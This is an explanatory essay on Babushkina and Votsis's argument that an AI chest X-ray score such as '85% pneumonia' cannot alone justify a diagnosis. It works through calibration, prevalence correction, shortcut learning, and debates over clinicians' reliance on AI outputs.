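# Dina Babushkina and Athanasios Votsis on epistemic constraints in AI-assisted diagnosis

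## The paper and the reasoning it examines

Hospitals can use artificial intelligence (AI) to help read medical images such as chest X-rays. A typical system lists possible diseases or abnormalities with a number beside each, and a doctor has to decide what the numbers mean for the patient. In *Epistemo-ethical constraints on AI-human decision making for diagnostic purposes*, Dina Babushkina and Athanasios Votsis (2022) imagine a doctor whose screen shows "85% pneumonia, 10% cancer, and 5% tuberculosis", and ask whether the doctor may conclude that the patient probably has pneumonia. They argue that the output alone does not justify this conclusion, because the 85% is not the patient's chance of having pneumonia, although it appears to be. They use the term "epistemo-ethical constraints" for the ethical limits on a decision that come from how much an AI output can support.

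The paper appeared online on 19 April 2022 in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*. Babushkina and Votsis both worked at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, she in philosophy and he in governance and technology for sustainability. Her staff page describes her approach as "ethics-through-epistemology", the view that solving an ethical problem about AI requires understanding how the system transforms information and how its output relates to knowledge. In a profile for a federation of Dutch technical universities, Votsis gives his background as semiotics (the study of signs and meaning), spatial planning, spatial economics and geography. Her interest in knowledge and his in signs both show in the paper, which treats a diagnostic score as a sign and examines what it refers to.

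Six months earlier, Babushkina and Votsis had published *Disruption, technology and the question of (artificial) identity* (2021), about people who depend on a device so closely that a change to it disrupts their own thinking. For example, a software update might wreck the system of calendars and notes by which someone runs their life. In a footnote they set aside "hybrid agency", which concerns action and decision making. The 2022 paper takes up the decision making. It also develops their earlier complaint that people talk about technology in metaphors and so expect the wrong things of it.

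### How an image classifier works

The systems at issue are deep neural networks, which are programs with many layers of adjustable numbers, called weights, that developers fit to labelled examples. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) built CheXNet, one of the two chest X-ray systems that the paper cites, using 112,120 chest X-rays of 30,805 patients. Another research group had already labelled these images with a program that picked out up to 14 findings per image from the radiology reports.

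Rajpurkar and colleagues shrank each image to 224 by 224 pixels. The computer processes each image as a grid of brightness values. The network multiplies those values by weights, adds up the results and passes them to the next layer. After 121 layers, it outputs a single number between 0 and 1, which is the score for pneumonia.

The network's scores are useless at first, and training reduces their error. If an image has the pneumonia label and the network's score is p, the error is −log p; if the image lacks the label, the error is −log(1 − p). For a labelled image, a score of 0.9 gives an error of 0.11, while a score of 0.1 gives an error of 2.30. The training program works out which small change to each weight would lower the error, makes the changes, and goes on to the next batch of 16 images. The developers kept the version with the lowest error on 6,351 images from other patients. After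 that the weights stay fixed, and the network scores each new X-ray with the same arithmetic.

There is one complication, and it bears directly on what "85%" can mean. Because images with the pneumonia label were a small minority, Rajpurkar and colleagues made errors on them count for more. They multiplied the error on each pneumonia image by the share of images without pneumonia, and the error on every other image by the share with it. This stops the network from scoring well by giving everyone a low number, but it also inflates the scores. Call the share of training images with the label b, and take a group of similar-looking images of which a fraction q have the label. The score that minimises the weighted error for that group is

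p = (1 − b)q / [(1 − b)q + b(1 − q)].

If one training image in 100 has the label, a score of 85% corresponds to a q of about 5%. A doctor who read the raw score as the chance of pneumonia would overestimate that chance by a factor of about 16. This problem is specific to this version of the network, since the version for all 14 findings uses an unweighted error. Babushkina and Votsis do not mention it, and their argument against reading the score as a probability is more philosophical.

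### Scores that share a total and scores that stand alone

With several labels, developers have to choose how to turn the network's raw final numbers into percentages. One method, softmax, raises the constant e to the power of each raw number and divides by the sum, which forces the percentages to add up to 100. The other puts each raw number z separately through a function called the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−z), and the results can add up to anything. Here are both methods applied to the same raw numbers, chosen so that softmax produces the example from the paper:

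| Label | Raw number | Softmax | Separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 2.83 | 85% | 94% |
| Cancer | 0.69 | 10% | 67% |
| Tuberculosis | 0.00 | 5% | 50% |

Softmax shows only how the labels compare with each other. If all three raw numbers were lowered by 10, the softmax column would not change, but the separate scores would all fall below 0.1%. A patient with healthy lungs or a fourth disease would still get three percentages adding up to 100, unless the developers had included a label for "none of these". A patient with both pneumonia and cancer could not score high on both.

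The percentages in the paper's example look like softmax output because 85, 10 and 5 add up to 100, but neither of the systems it cites produces disease probabilities that way. The 14-finding version of CheXNet applies a sigmoid to each finding. In *CheXpert*, Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) also trained networks that give a separate probability for each of 14 findings. One variant used softmax, but only across "positive", "negative" and "uncertain" within a single finding, so the probabilities of different diseases don't have to add up to 100%.

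The labels differ too, since neither system has one for cancer or tuberculosis. CheXNet has "mass" and "nodule", and CheXpert has "lung lesion", which describe what is visible on the image without specifying its cause. Pneumonia is a less clear case. Irvin and colleagues included it "despite being a clinical diagnosis", to represent images that suggested infection, and their labelling program marked it as uncertain in 15,658 training studies and as positive in only 4,576. Neither network had the patient's history. Rajpurkar and colleagues point out that fever and cough can justify calling a shadow "pneumonia" when a radiologist would otherwise describe it in vaguer terms.

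Babushkina and Votsis call their example hypothetical and similar to what CheXpert generates, but the similarity is loose. Their three percentages add up to 100, so they look like a ranking of rival diagnoses, whereas CheXpert scores each condition separately. This difference makes the doctor's reasoning look more natural than it would be with the real system. No one would be tempted to rule out a lung lesion with a separate score of 80% because pneumonia scored 85%. Still, a lone CheXNet score, which the paper renders as "pneumonia positive (85%)", can lead a doctor to much the same conclusion, so the problem does not depend on softmax.

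### From the screen to the prescription

Babushkina and Votsis begin with a domestic case before turning to medicine. A parent wants to give a child a dog, and an image classifier has returned "85% dog, 15% wolf" for the animal on offer. They ask whether that is a good reason to bring it home. They then raise the stakes, first by having the result decide whether the animal lives, and then by replacing the animal with a patient. Their concern is what matters to the person who bears the harm. For the patient, that is whether she really has pneumonia, because a mistake can mean the wrong treatment, extra suffering or death. They leave aside whether it might sometimes be sensible for an unsure doctor to go along with the system.

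They split the doctor's reasoning into four steps:

1. The output of the system is "85% pneumonia, 10% cancer, 5% tuberculosis".
2. The patient is most likely suffering from pneumonia.
3. The patient has pneumonia.
4. The patient should get treatment for pneumonia.

Only the first step comes from the machine; the other three are the doctor's. In the second, the doctor goes from a percentage next to a word on the screen to a claim about a person's lungs, though this feels like just reading the screen aloud. Babushkina and Votsis hold that only a correct account of how the network arrives at its percentage can justify that inference.

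Each step depends on the one before it, so an early error undermines every step that follows. If the 85% does not show that pneumonia is likely, the doctor has no grounds for the second step, and so none for the third or fourth. The treatment might still be right, but only by luck. If the patient had cancer, they would take drugs for pneumonia while the cancer went untreated, and the doctor could not defend the choice by citing the 85%.

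There is a further gap between "most likely" and "has". Even if 85% were a true frequency, 15 of every 100 patients with this result would have something else. A careful doctor could avoid that gap by weighing the harm of needless drugs against the harm of delay, without ever asserting that the patient has pneumonia. That is a reasonable way to treat people under uncertainty, and the four-step chain does not include it. But it does not make the inference sound, because the doctor would still need a probability and would take it from the second step. The argument therefore depends mainly on the move from the first step to the second.

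Babushkina and Votsis call the chain "intuitively appealing" and trace its appeal to the language people use to describe neural networks. They offer no survey or experiment to show that doctors reason this way.

### Human words for machine steps

Babushkina and Votsis call this sort of decision hybrid decision making, because some of its steps are machine computations and others are human judgements. They draw it as a sequence that runs from data processing to the model's output, then to a human inference, a human decision and the practical consequences. On their view, the machine's part can't substitute for human thinking in the way a second radiologist's work could. It yields a different kind of product, and the next person in the sequence has to know what kind. They use the term "machine epistemology" for how an AI system arrives at its output and what that output can support.

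Developers describe the network in words that can mislead doctors. They speak of a training stage, in which it "learns", and a prediction stage, in which it handles new images. Babushkina and Votsis observe that these words come from two different human activities. In one, a person looks at many dogs, forms a concept of a dog, and applies it to the next animal. In the other, a person watches something happen repeatedly, finds a rule, and predicts when it will happen again. "Learning" to recognise pneumonia suggests the first activity and "prediction" suggests the second, so a doctor who has absorbed both terms may take "85% pneumonia" to mean that this case closely fits the concept of pneumonia, or that 85 in 100 such cases turned out to be pneumonia. Babushkina and Votsis reject both readings and propose more neutral names for the two stages, "pattern calculation" and "projection".

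Among engineers, "prediction" is a harmless technical term. When Rajpurkar and colleagues write of the "predicted probability" that an image contains a finding, they plainly don't mean a future event. Babushkina and Votsis are concerned about how the term is understood by doctors, most of whom have at best a general idea of how a network operates, and whose training in statistics, if any, probably dealt with the frequencies of repeated events.

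An anonymous reviewer of the paper raised a harder objection. Scientists do not yet know how the brain draws conclusions, so human thinking might turn out to resemble what a neural network does, and then the same criticisms would apply to doctors. Babushkina and Votsis reply that they are discussing the standards for knowledge, which do not depend on brain mechanisms, and that anyone who claims the two processes are identical has to prove it. The first part of the reply is sound, because a doctor's conclusion needs good grounds however the brain produced it. The second part asks too much, because the objection requires only that the two processes be similar in the respects that matter for diagnosis, which is a far weaker claim than identity.

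The paper deals only with deep neural networks that classify images. Babushkina and Votsis expect the argument to apply, with changes, to other neural networks, but they advise analyzing each type of machine learning separately. By that advice, a language model that reads a patient's notes and writes a diagnosis would need its own analysis. They also describe their sequence as a deliberate simplification. Real diagnosis draws on much more than one image, and they isolate this part of it because of the danger of overreliance, which means giving an AI output more weight in a decision than it can support. They have in mind cases in which a doctor considers only the output or gives it extra weight by default.

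## What "85% pneumonia" means

Babushkina and Votsis reject two readings of "85% pneumonia", resemblance to pneumonia and frequency among similar cases, and propose a third, taken from fuzzy set theory. Their argument against the resemblance reading starts from how words get their meaning.

### Label, data-carrier and pattern

On a traditional account in semiotics, the word "pneumonia" has meaning because it connects an idea in people's minds with a real condition of the lungs. Babushkina and Votsis argue that the network's output makes no such connection. They call an output like "85% pneumonia" a machine concept, to distinguish it from the human concept of pneumonia, and trace its meaning to a data-carrier, a label and a pattern.

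The data-carrier is the digital file that the network processes in place of the patient. An X-ray image captures one part of the body at one moment, so it leaves out most of what a doctor could learn from an examination. It also includes irrelevant details, such as the collarbones, the tubes and the lettering in the corner, and nothing in the file separates them from the lungs. A radiologist ignores these details without effort, but the network's calculations include them all.

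The label is the word developers attach to a set of images. A doctor associates "pneumonia" with causes, symptoms and treatments, but in training the word only marks which images belong together. Developers could replace it with "class 7" without changing the model's weights.

The pattern for a label is the weighted combination of image features that gives images with that label a score close to 1. Babushkina and Votsis hold that networks create patterns to match labels rather than discover them. A person looking for what several cases have in common may find nothing, but training always produces some set of weights. The network then scores every new X-ray against the same labels, whatever it shows.

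They conclude that the output supports only a judgement of trivial similarity, meaning likeness in any feature, even one irrelevant to the disease. A dog and an oyster are alike because both are alive, and any two things are alike because both exist. If the score reflects only such likeness, it can't show that the patient's lungs resemble those of people with pneumonia.

Babushkina and Votsis describe training too crudely, as working out an average intensity for each pixel. Medical systems mostly use convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the whole image. Lambert, Forbes and colleagues (2022) explain in *Trustworthy clinical AI solutions* that this picks out features regardless of their position or scale. Training also does not weight all pixels alike, although every pixel enters the calculation. A feature that is equally common in images with and without the label does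 little to reduce the error, so it ends up with little influence on the score.

Babushkina and Votsis anticipate this objection and answer it with the case of a wolf that a network identifies only by the snow around it. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) describes an experiment that shows how this can happen. The experimenters trained a classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's appearance. The experimenters had deliberately made a bad classifier to see whether people would notice. Of 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course, 12 mentioned the snow at first, and 25 did after seeing which parts of the image had determined the result.

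But snow separated the two labels perfectly in those 20 photographs, so it was not a trivial feature. The example shows that training favours whatever distinguishes the labels in the training images, even if it isn't part of the animal. This is a narrower complaint than one about trivial similarity, but it is more worrying for medicine because such a classifier can do very well in tests.

### Patterns that fail on new images

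Good experimental evidence supports the claim that a network will always produce some pattern. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) took a standard set of photographs in ten categories and replaced the correct labels with random ones, so there was no real pattern to discover. A network with about 1.6 million weights still reached 100% accuracy on the training photographs. Philosophers and theorists still puzzle over this result, which *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) discusses at length.

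On photographs from outside the training set, however, the network got about 10% right, which is no better than guessing. The same network, trained in the same way on the correct labels, got about 86%. So a network will always produce a pattern, but the pattern may not work on new images, and developers can check this by testing it on images they held back. The 86% also counts against Babushkina and Votsis's statement that a pattern applies reliably only to the images it came from.

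This kind of test can miss a model's reliance on an irrelevant cue if the held-back images share that cue with the training images. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues retrained the CheXNet design on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Only 1.2% of the NIH images had the pneumonia label, compared with 34.2% of those from Mount Sinai, so the hospital alone was a good predictor of the label.

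They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen image with pneumonia scores higher than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network reached 0.931 on unseen images from the same two hospitals but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. A rule that ranked patients by hospital alone, without using the images, reached 0.861 on the two-hospital set.

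The X-rays gave the hospital away. A second network sorted NIH and Mount Sinai images by origin with more than 99.9% accuracy, helped by details such as the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. To check that the difference in pneumonia rates was to blame, Zech and colleagues put together training sets of equal size that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. With 5% at each, the AUC was 0.739 on images from the two hospitals and 0.732 on those from Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it was 0.899 and 0.641. The network looked much better at home and did no better elsewhere, and probably worse. (Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so its figures are rough.)

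Newer systems still have the problem. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add one abnormality at a time to normal chest X-rays, then tested four existing models on the results. Each addition also changed the scores for other abnormalities. Adding fluid in the lungs, for instance, changed the score for a hernia. Some of these changes came from the generator, which often enlarged the heart as well. Still, a hernia score that depends on fluid in the lungs doesn't measure only resemblance to a hernia, which is roughly what Babushkina and Votsis would expect.

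Another recent experiment provides evidence for Babushkina and Votsis's view, and then evidence against it. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, studied collapsed lungs, which doctors often treat with a chest drain. They built a training set in which a drain appeared in 75% of the images with a collapsed lung and 25% of those without. The resulting network had an AUC of 0.995 on images where the presence or absence of a drain matched the diagnosis. On images where it didn't match, the AUC was 0.226, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

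They then adjusted the scores separately for images with and without a drain, to cancel out the difference in disease rates. They didn't change the network's weights, and the AUC became 0.73 on both kinds of image, so the network must have been detecting something besides the drain. Some of that may have been other irrelevant cues, but networks can also detect real signs of disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained an image generator to make X-rays without COVID-19 look like X-rays with it. The generator altered the corner markers and also clouded both lungs, as the disease does. The score seems to reflect both signs of disease and irrelevant cues, and the doctor can't tell from the number how much each contributed.

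The reviewer who compared human thinking with a network's could have pointed out that a tired radiologist may also diagnose a collapsed lung from a chest drain. She would also be making a mistake by the standards for knowledge that Babushkina and Votsis appealed to in their reply. But she can catch it, because she knows that a drain is a treatment patients get after the diagnosis. Nothing in the network's training marks the drain as a different kind of thing from the collapsed lung. Kina and Petersen had to supply that knowledge when they sorted the images.

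### The score as a frequency

Babushkina and Votsis object to reading the percentage as a frequency, because the network would need data on how often pneumonia occurs, either across a population or over time. The training images are not a representative sample of any population, and they contain no sequence of events. The diseases are also not mutually exclusive. The network processes spatial patterns, they argue, so reading its percentages as frequencies assumes information it was never given.

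But a network needs no concept of an event for its scores to track frequencies. Take 100 training images so alike that the network gives them all the same score p, and suppose 85 of them have the pneumonia label. With the standard, unweighted loss, the average error is

−0.85 log p − 0.15 log(1 − p).

A score of 0.5 gives an error of 0.69 and a score of 0.99 gives 0.70. The lowest error, 0.42, comes at a score of 0.85. In general, the best score for a group of similar images is the share of them that have the label. Training therefore pushes the score towards the probability of the label given the image, in the population the training images came from.

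The score can be an inaccurate estimate of the probability. In *Assessing Deep Neural Networks as Probability Estimators* (2021), Pan, Kuo and colleagues generated 9,000 artificial datasets with known probabilities, trained a network on each, and compared the scores with the true probabilities. The worst errors came where examples were scarce and nearly all from one category. The researchers also warn that labelled samples may misrepresent the real population, since people tend to leave out the cases they are unsure of. This is close to Babushkina and Votsis's objection, but it concerns which population the probability describes and gives no reason to deny that the score estimates a probability.

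*Utility-Probability Duality of Neural Networks* (Huang and Yuan, 2023) is more helpful to Babushkina and Votsis. Huang and Yuan found that translation networks gave an empty translation a far higher probability than a good human one, and they propose treating a trained network as a ranking of options instead of a probability model. But their evidence comes from long outputs generated word by word, and a single score for an X-ray is a much simpler case.

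Researchers can measure whether a system's scores match real frequencies. A system is well calibrated if 85% of the cases it scores at 85% have the disease, and likewise for every other score. (Babushkina and Votsis also use "calibration" to mean training, which is a different sense.) In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) added classifiers to an existing medical image model and tested how well they detected collapsed lungs and enlarged hearts. The AUC ranged from 0.839 to 0.905, but every classifier was miscalibrated to some degree, mostly through overconfidence.

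A model can rank images well and still be poorly calibrated, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score would leave the AUC unchanged but ruin any calibration. The worst calibration was for collapsed lungs in a Spanish dataset, where only 82 of 21,770 test images showed the condition, so that calibration estimate is uncertain. A doctor can't assume that a score of 85% is calibrated. But calling it miscalibrated already treats it as an estimate of a frequency, though a bad one.

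### The same score in another clinic

Even a perfectly calibrated score can mislead when the patients change. Suppose that half the training cases had pneumonia, and that a score of 85% was calibrated for them. The doctor works in a clinic where only 5% of the patients who get an X-ray have pneumonia. Suppose also that nothing else differs, so that patients with pneumonia have the same range of X-rays in both places, and so do patients without it. If 17% of the patients with pneumonia and 3% of the others have an X-ray that scores 85%, the numbers work out like this:

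| | Training cases | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Patients with pneumonia | 1,000 | 100 |
| Score of 85%, with pneumonia | 170 | 17 |
| Score of 85%, without pneumonia | 30 | 57 |
| Share of those scores with pneumonia | 85% | 23% |

The calculation is shorter with odds. A probability of 85% means odds of 0.85/0.15 = 5.67. The odds were even in the training set before anyone looked at the X-ray, so the image multiplies them by 5.67. In the clinic they start at 0.05/0.95 = 0.0526. Multiplying gives 5.67 × 0.0526 = 0.298, and 0.298/1.298 is about 23%. Kina and Petersen use the general formula for a score r, where π is the training prevalence (the share of cases with the disease) and π* is the new one:

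corrected score = (π*/π)r / [(π*/π)r + ((1 − π*)/(1 − π))(1 − r)].

A doctor in this clinic who concluded that the patient most likely had pneumonia would be wrong 77% of the time. So the output alone does not justify the second step of the four-step chain, and Babushkina and Votsis are right that the output's meaning depends on the images used in training.

This does not support Babushkina and Votsis's stronger claim that the score gives no information about how probable pneumonia is. The correction works only because 85% was already a probability for the training cases. The result is also useful to the doctor, since raising the patient's chance of pneumonia from 5% to 23% may well justify another test. To calculate it, she needs to know the prevalence of pneumonia in the training cases and among her patients, and whether the score was calibrated, but she doesn't need a different concept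 of uncertainty.

Hospitals rarely differ only in prevalence. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays in the study by Zech and colleagues came from portable scanners, which were used for patients too unstable to go to the radiology department, and the labelling program counted a report as positive even if it mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. Zech and colleagues measured calibration slopes, which equal 1 when observed frequencies rise in step with the scores. The slope was 0.047 for a network trained at Mount Sinai and tested on NIH images, and 10.4 the other way round. The formula would correct only the part of that mismatch that comes from prevalence.

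### Fuzzy sets and Hans's eggs

Babushkina and Votsis base their own reading on fuzzy sets, which Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965. An animal either belongs to the ordinary set of dogs or doesn't, but membership of a fuzzy set comes in degrees. A lukewarm bath belongs partly with hot things and partly with cold ones, and no further measurement would settle which it really is. On this reading, the output in their example places the X-ray in three overlapping sets, to degrees of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05. These are sets of labelled images, so a high degree shows only that the X-ray strongly matches whatever features the model learned from the images labelled "pneumonia".

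For decision-making, Babushkina and Votsis interpret these degrees as possibility in Zadeh's sense, meaning how easily one can apply a description to a case. In Zadeh's example, Hans can easily eat three eggs for breakfast, so the possibility is 1, but he seldom does, so the probability is only 0.1. A doctor who took "85% pneumonia" as a possibility would know that she still had to find out how probable pneumonia was. This interpretation is therefore useful as a warning, but less convincing as an account of what the number is.

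One difficulty with reading these figures as possibilities is that possibilities need not add up to 1. If Hans can easily eat three eggs, he can easily eat one or two, so each of those numbers has a possibility of 1 and the total is well above 1. The usual rule is that the largest possibility must equal 1, because at least one option has to be fully possible if the list is complete. The figures 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05 break this rule. They add up to 1 instead, as probabilities must and softmax outputs always do.

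Dividing all three by the largest gives 1, 0.12 and 0.06, which fits the rule. But then the top label always counts as fully possible, even for the skull X-ray that Pedersen and colleagues found in one of their chest datasets.

Separate scores for each disease suit the proposal better, since they need not add up to 100%. But they come from the same kind of training, in which each image either has a label or lacks it. If 85 of 100 similar images show clear-cut pneumonia and the other 15 clear-cut cancer, the pneumonia score will be about 0.85 even though none of the cases is vague. Fuzzy membership would be a more natural reading if radiologists had graded each training image by how well the word "pneumonia" fitted it.

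The proposal is also hard to reconcile with Babushkina and Votsis's first argument. They object to the resemblance reading because the output concerns files and labels, not diseases, but then take the same output to show how possible it is that the patient has pneumonia. They admit that the network's degrees may not match how readily a person would apply the word. But if the gap between label and disease prevents us from reading the output as a probability of pneumonia, it also prevents us from reading it as a possibility of pneumonia. If evidence that the labels match real diagnoses can close the gap, it closes it for both readings, and a probability is more useful to the doctor because she can correct it for her own clinic.

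## When a clinician may rely on the output

Babushkina and Votsis conclude that a doctor may use the output, but that it cannot by itself support a diagnosis or a treatment. The inference to "most likely pneumonia" "requires proof from an independent source". Without that proof, a doctor who chooses the right treatment does so only by accident.

Medical evidence usually changes the probability of a diagnosis rather than strictly proving it. In the clinic where an X-ray score of 85% raised a patient's chance of pneumonia from 5% to 23%, suppose the patient also has a fever and crackling sounds in the chest, a combination ten times as common in people with pneumonia as in people without it. If those signs are independent of the X-ray, they raise the odds from 0.298 to 2.98, which is a 75% chance. Without the X-ray, the same signs would have raised the chance from 5% to only 34%. The output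 made a large difference, although it could not have justified the diagnosis alone.

Babushkina and Votsis also hold that, before any such calculation, the doctor must ask whether she is entitled to count the output as evidence at all. She has to consider whether she can verify it independently, and whether she has grounds for treating it as something like an expert opinion or is just assuming so. They regard this as an ethical duty because the patient suffers if the assumption is wrong.

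### The obligation to evaluate reasons

In *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe* (2025), Babushkina develops this duty into a general account of responsibility. She argues that people must evaluate their reasons for acting, including any AI output, while harm is still avoidable. Other philosophers writing about AI and responsibility mostly focus on whom to blame after something has gone wrong.

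She returns to the parent who wants a dog. This time the parent cannot see the animal and has only the output of a classifier called the "Best Classification System Ever". It has a high success rate, but the parent doesn't know that it recognises wolves by the snow behind them. The parent's rule starts as "adopt the animal if it is a dog". But people can act only on what they believe, so the rule becomes "adopt it if I am right that it is a dog". Since the classifier is the only source of information, the rule finally becomes "adopt it if the output is a good reason to believe that it is a dog". If the output isn't a good reason, the parent doesn't know enough to decide, and must either look for confirmation or knowingly take the risk.

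Babushkina holds that a belief formed from such an output is not knowledge, because when it is true, this is "largely due to epistemic luck". She adds that relying on AI for information can harm people's epistemic agency by undermining their ability to acquire knowledge. She concludes that nobody should use AI in a decision without some further way of checking the truth.

The parent could check either by learning more about this animal or by finding out how the classifier performs on photographs without snow. Much of the disagreement about medical AI is over whether the second kind of check is enough.

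### Errors, mistakes and two diagnosticians

In a separate paper on diagnostic mistakes, Babushkina explains why the doctor is responsible for checking the output. She defines an error as any gap between a result and the truth, whereas a mistake requires an agent who was trying to get the answer right and was free to proceed differently. A blood pressure monitor with a low battery produces an error, and a nurse who ignores the battery warning and relies on the reading makes a mistake. If a neural network is a tool like the monitor, blaming it for a misdiagnosis leaves nobody answerable for the harm.

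The same paper compares two imaginary diagnosticians assessing a patient with fatigue, chest pain and difficulty breathing. The first does only what an image classifier does. She compares his X-ray with patterns that a technician calculated from images someone else had labelled, and reports that it is 10% similar to one pattern, 40% to another and 50% to a third. She never meets him, doesn't know that the picture shows lungs, and could do her job perfectly without finding out what is wrong with him. The second takes his history, examines him, orders any tests she needs, and checks her hypothesis against his symptoms.

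This is a good argument against replacing doctors with classifiers, which is what Babushkina opposed. It is weaker against a doctor using a classifier as one test among several, because it compares an ideal doctor with a single test working alone. Doctors already use blood tests, which don't take a history either, and Babushkina herself writes that using an AI system as a mere tool would be similar to using laboratory tests.

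### Luck and the coin

Babushkina argues that an output may be some reason for a belief without being a good one. She compares it with asking a random person on the street or flipping a coin, and writes that all of these provide some information, but none reliably.

The comparison with a coin toss is wrong, because a coin comes up heads equally often for patients with and without pneumonia. A toss would leave a 5% chance of pneumonia at 5%, whereas the X-ray score in the example raised it. Even the network that Zech and colleagues trained on X-rays from two hospitals did much better than chance on X-rays from Indiana.

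A doctor who relies on a correct output may be right only by luck. Someone who reads a stopped clock at a moment when it happens to be right has a true belief about the time but doesn't know the time, because the same method would have failed a minute later. Similarly, a network might give a high score for a collapsed lung mainly because it detects a chest drain, as in the experiment by Kina and Petersen. The score is correct for the patient with the drain, but it could easily be wrong for a patient whose lung collapsed an hour ago and who has no drain yet, and that patient needs the diagnosis more.

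But not every correct output is lucky in this way. Developers and hospitals can test whether a network still performs well when the drains, scanners and patients change. If it does, its correct results are not accidents, even if nobody can explain how it reaches them. Babushkina correctly objects that there is no guarantee of a correct classification in a new case, but no diagnostic test offers that guarantee.

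### Reliability without insight

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that evidence of this kind can justify a doctor's belief in a result. They accept that no human can follow the computations of a large network. Their position, called computational reliabilism, is that a doctor may believe a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They look for four kinds of evidence:

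- comparisons of the system's results with known solutions and experimental data
- robustness tests, which check whether a result is an artefact of the model
- the record of earlier successes and failures
- the judgement of experts

On this view, a doctor may trust a chemotherapy dose calculated by a well-tested system without knowing how the system calculated it. Durán and Jongsma point out that doctors already use MRI scanners without fully understanding how they work, and are still responsible for how they use them.

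Babushkina and Votsis disagree with Durán and Jongsma less than it seems. Babushkina and Votsis define trust in an AI system as belief in its reliability, and Durán and Jongsma's four kinds of evidence are grounds for that belief. Durán and Jongsma also deny that a justified belief is enough to justify an action. In their example, an algorithm detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups accept the prediction and put safety first. The final step in the four-step chain, from diagnosis to treatment, would therefore need its own justification even if the earlier steps were sound.

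Babushkina and Votsis want the doctor to know what kind of process produced the output, whereas Durán and Jongsma want her to know the model's limitations, even if she does not fully understand the algorithm. The comparison with laboratory tests mostly favours Durán and Jongsma. Few doctors could explain the chemistry of every blood test they order, but they can use the tests well if they know how often each is wrong and in which patients.

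The comparison is imperfect, though. People understand the chemistry of a blood test, so the laboratory can predict many of the things that would spoil a sample. Nobody has a list of the equivalent problems for a neural network, and such a list would probably have omitted a metal token in the corner of an X-ray. Moving a network to a new hospital is therefore riskier than moving a blood test, and good results in one place are weaker evidence about the next. Durán and Jongsma recognise this, noting that Watson for Oncology, a system that advises on cancer treatment, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen.

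Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2026) argue in *Epistemic authority and medical AI* that medicine looks for causes as well as accurate correlations, so AI belongs among doctors' tools and can't be a competing authority. A doctor can accept this and still rely on a well-tested score, as she relies on other tools, as long as the testing included patients like hers.

### Reasons a patient can use

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, sorts the debate into two positions. On the Validation View, a doctor may use an output if the system has passed the kind of testing that drugs and medical devices go through. Its supporters point out that doctors prescribe some drugs because randomised trials have shown that they work, even though their mechanism remains unknown after decades of research. On the Explanation View, the doctor also needs an explanation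 of why the system produced this particular output.

Holm defends the Explanation View for decisions that doctor and patient make together. In a case borrowed from other philosophers, a system recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. She will want to know why this is better than the alternatives. If her doctor can tell her only that the system is very accurate, she does not have enough to decide with. Holm concedes that in other cases validated accuracy alone may justify a doctor's deferring to an output.

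The case is persuasive about treatment, but it is less clear that an explanation of the output would help. The woman needs medical reasons, such as how often the cancer returns after each operation. A list of the inputs that most affected the system's ranking might not include such reasons, and her doctor could get those figures from clinical studies instead. A patient with suspected pneumonia mainly needs to know how sure the doctor is, and good validation data can settle that. Holm argues more convincingly that an output can never determine a treatment, however accurate it is, because the choice also depends on what the patient values. One patient might refuse a treatment that would end an activity she cares about, and another might refuse it for religious reasons.

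Van Baalen, Boon and Verhoef, in *How Artificial Intelligence can support the practice of doctors*, propose that the system look for similarities between patients and for patterns in more data than a person could review. The doctor combines its findings with everything else she knows about the patient, consults colleagues and takes responsibility for the conclusion. They call this combination "hybrid intelligence", an idea for which Babushkina and Votsis cite them. In *From clinical decision support to clinical reasoning support systems*, the paper on which the article is based, they add that the system should show which factors led to its advice, so that the doctor can judge whether those factors make medical sense. For example, a doctor who saw a chest drain among them would know to discount the score.

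All of this assumes that doctors are good at combining an output with their own judgement.

### How radiologists combine the two

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested that assumption on professional radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023, revised November 2025). Their data cover 227 radiologists and 324 chest X-rays in three experimental designs. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) describes the first design, in which 159 radiologists each read 60 cases and gave probabilities for possible abnormalities. They saw only the X-ray for 15 cases, the X-ray and the AI's probabilities for 15, the X-ray and the patient's clinical history for 15, and all three for the other 15.

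Agarwal and colleagues report that the clinical history improved the radiologists' assessments, which favors Babushkina's second diagnostician. The AI's probabilities did not improve the assessments on average. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which compares this experiment with a newer one, attributes this lack of improvement to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they neglected the overlap between those predictions and their own information.

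The second error is easier to see with numbers. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist notices a shadow that multiplies the odds by 6, which raises the probability to 40%. The AI also gives 40%. If it has detected something independent of the shadow, she should multiply the odds by 6 again, which gives 80%. If it has only reacted to the same shadow, the probability is still 40%. If she ignores the overlap, she will say 80% in both cases.

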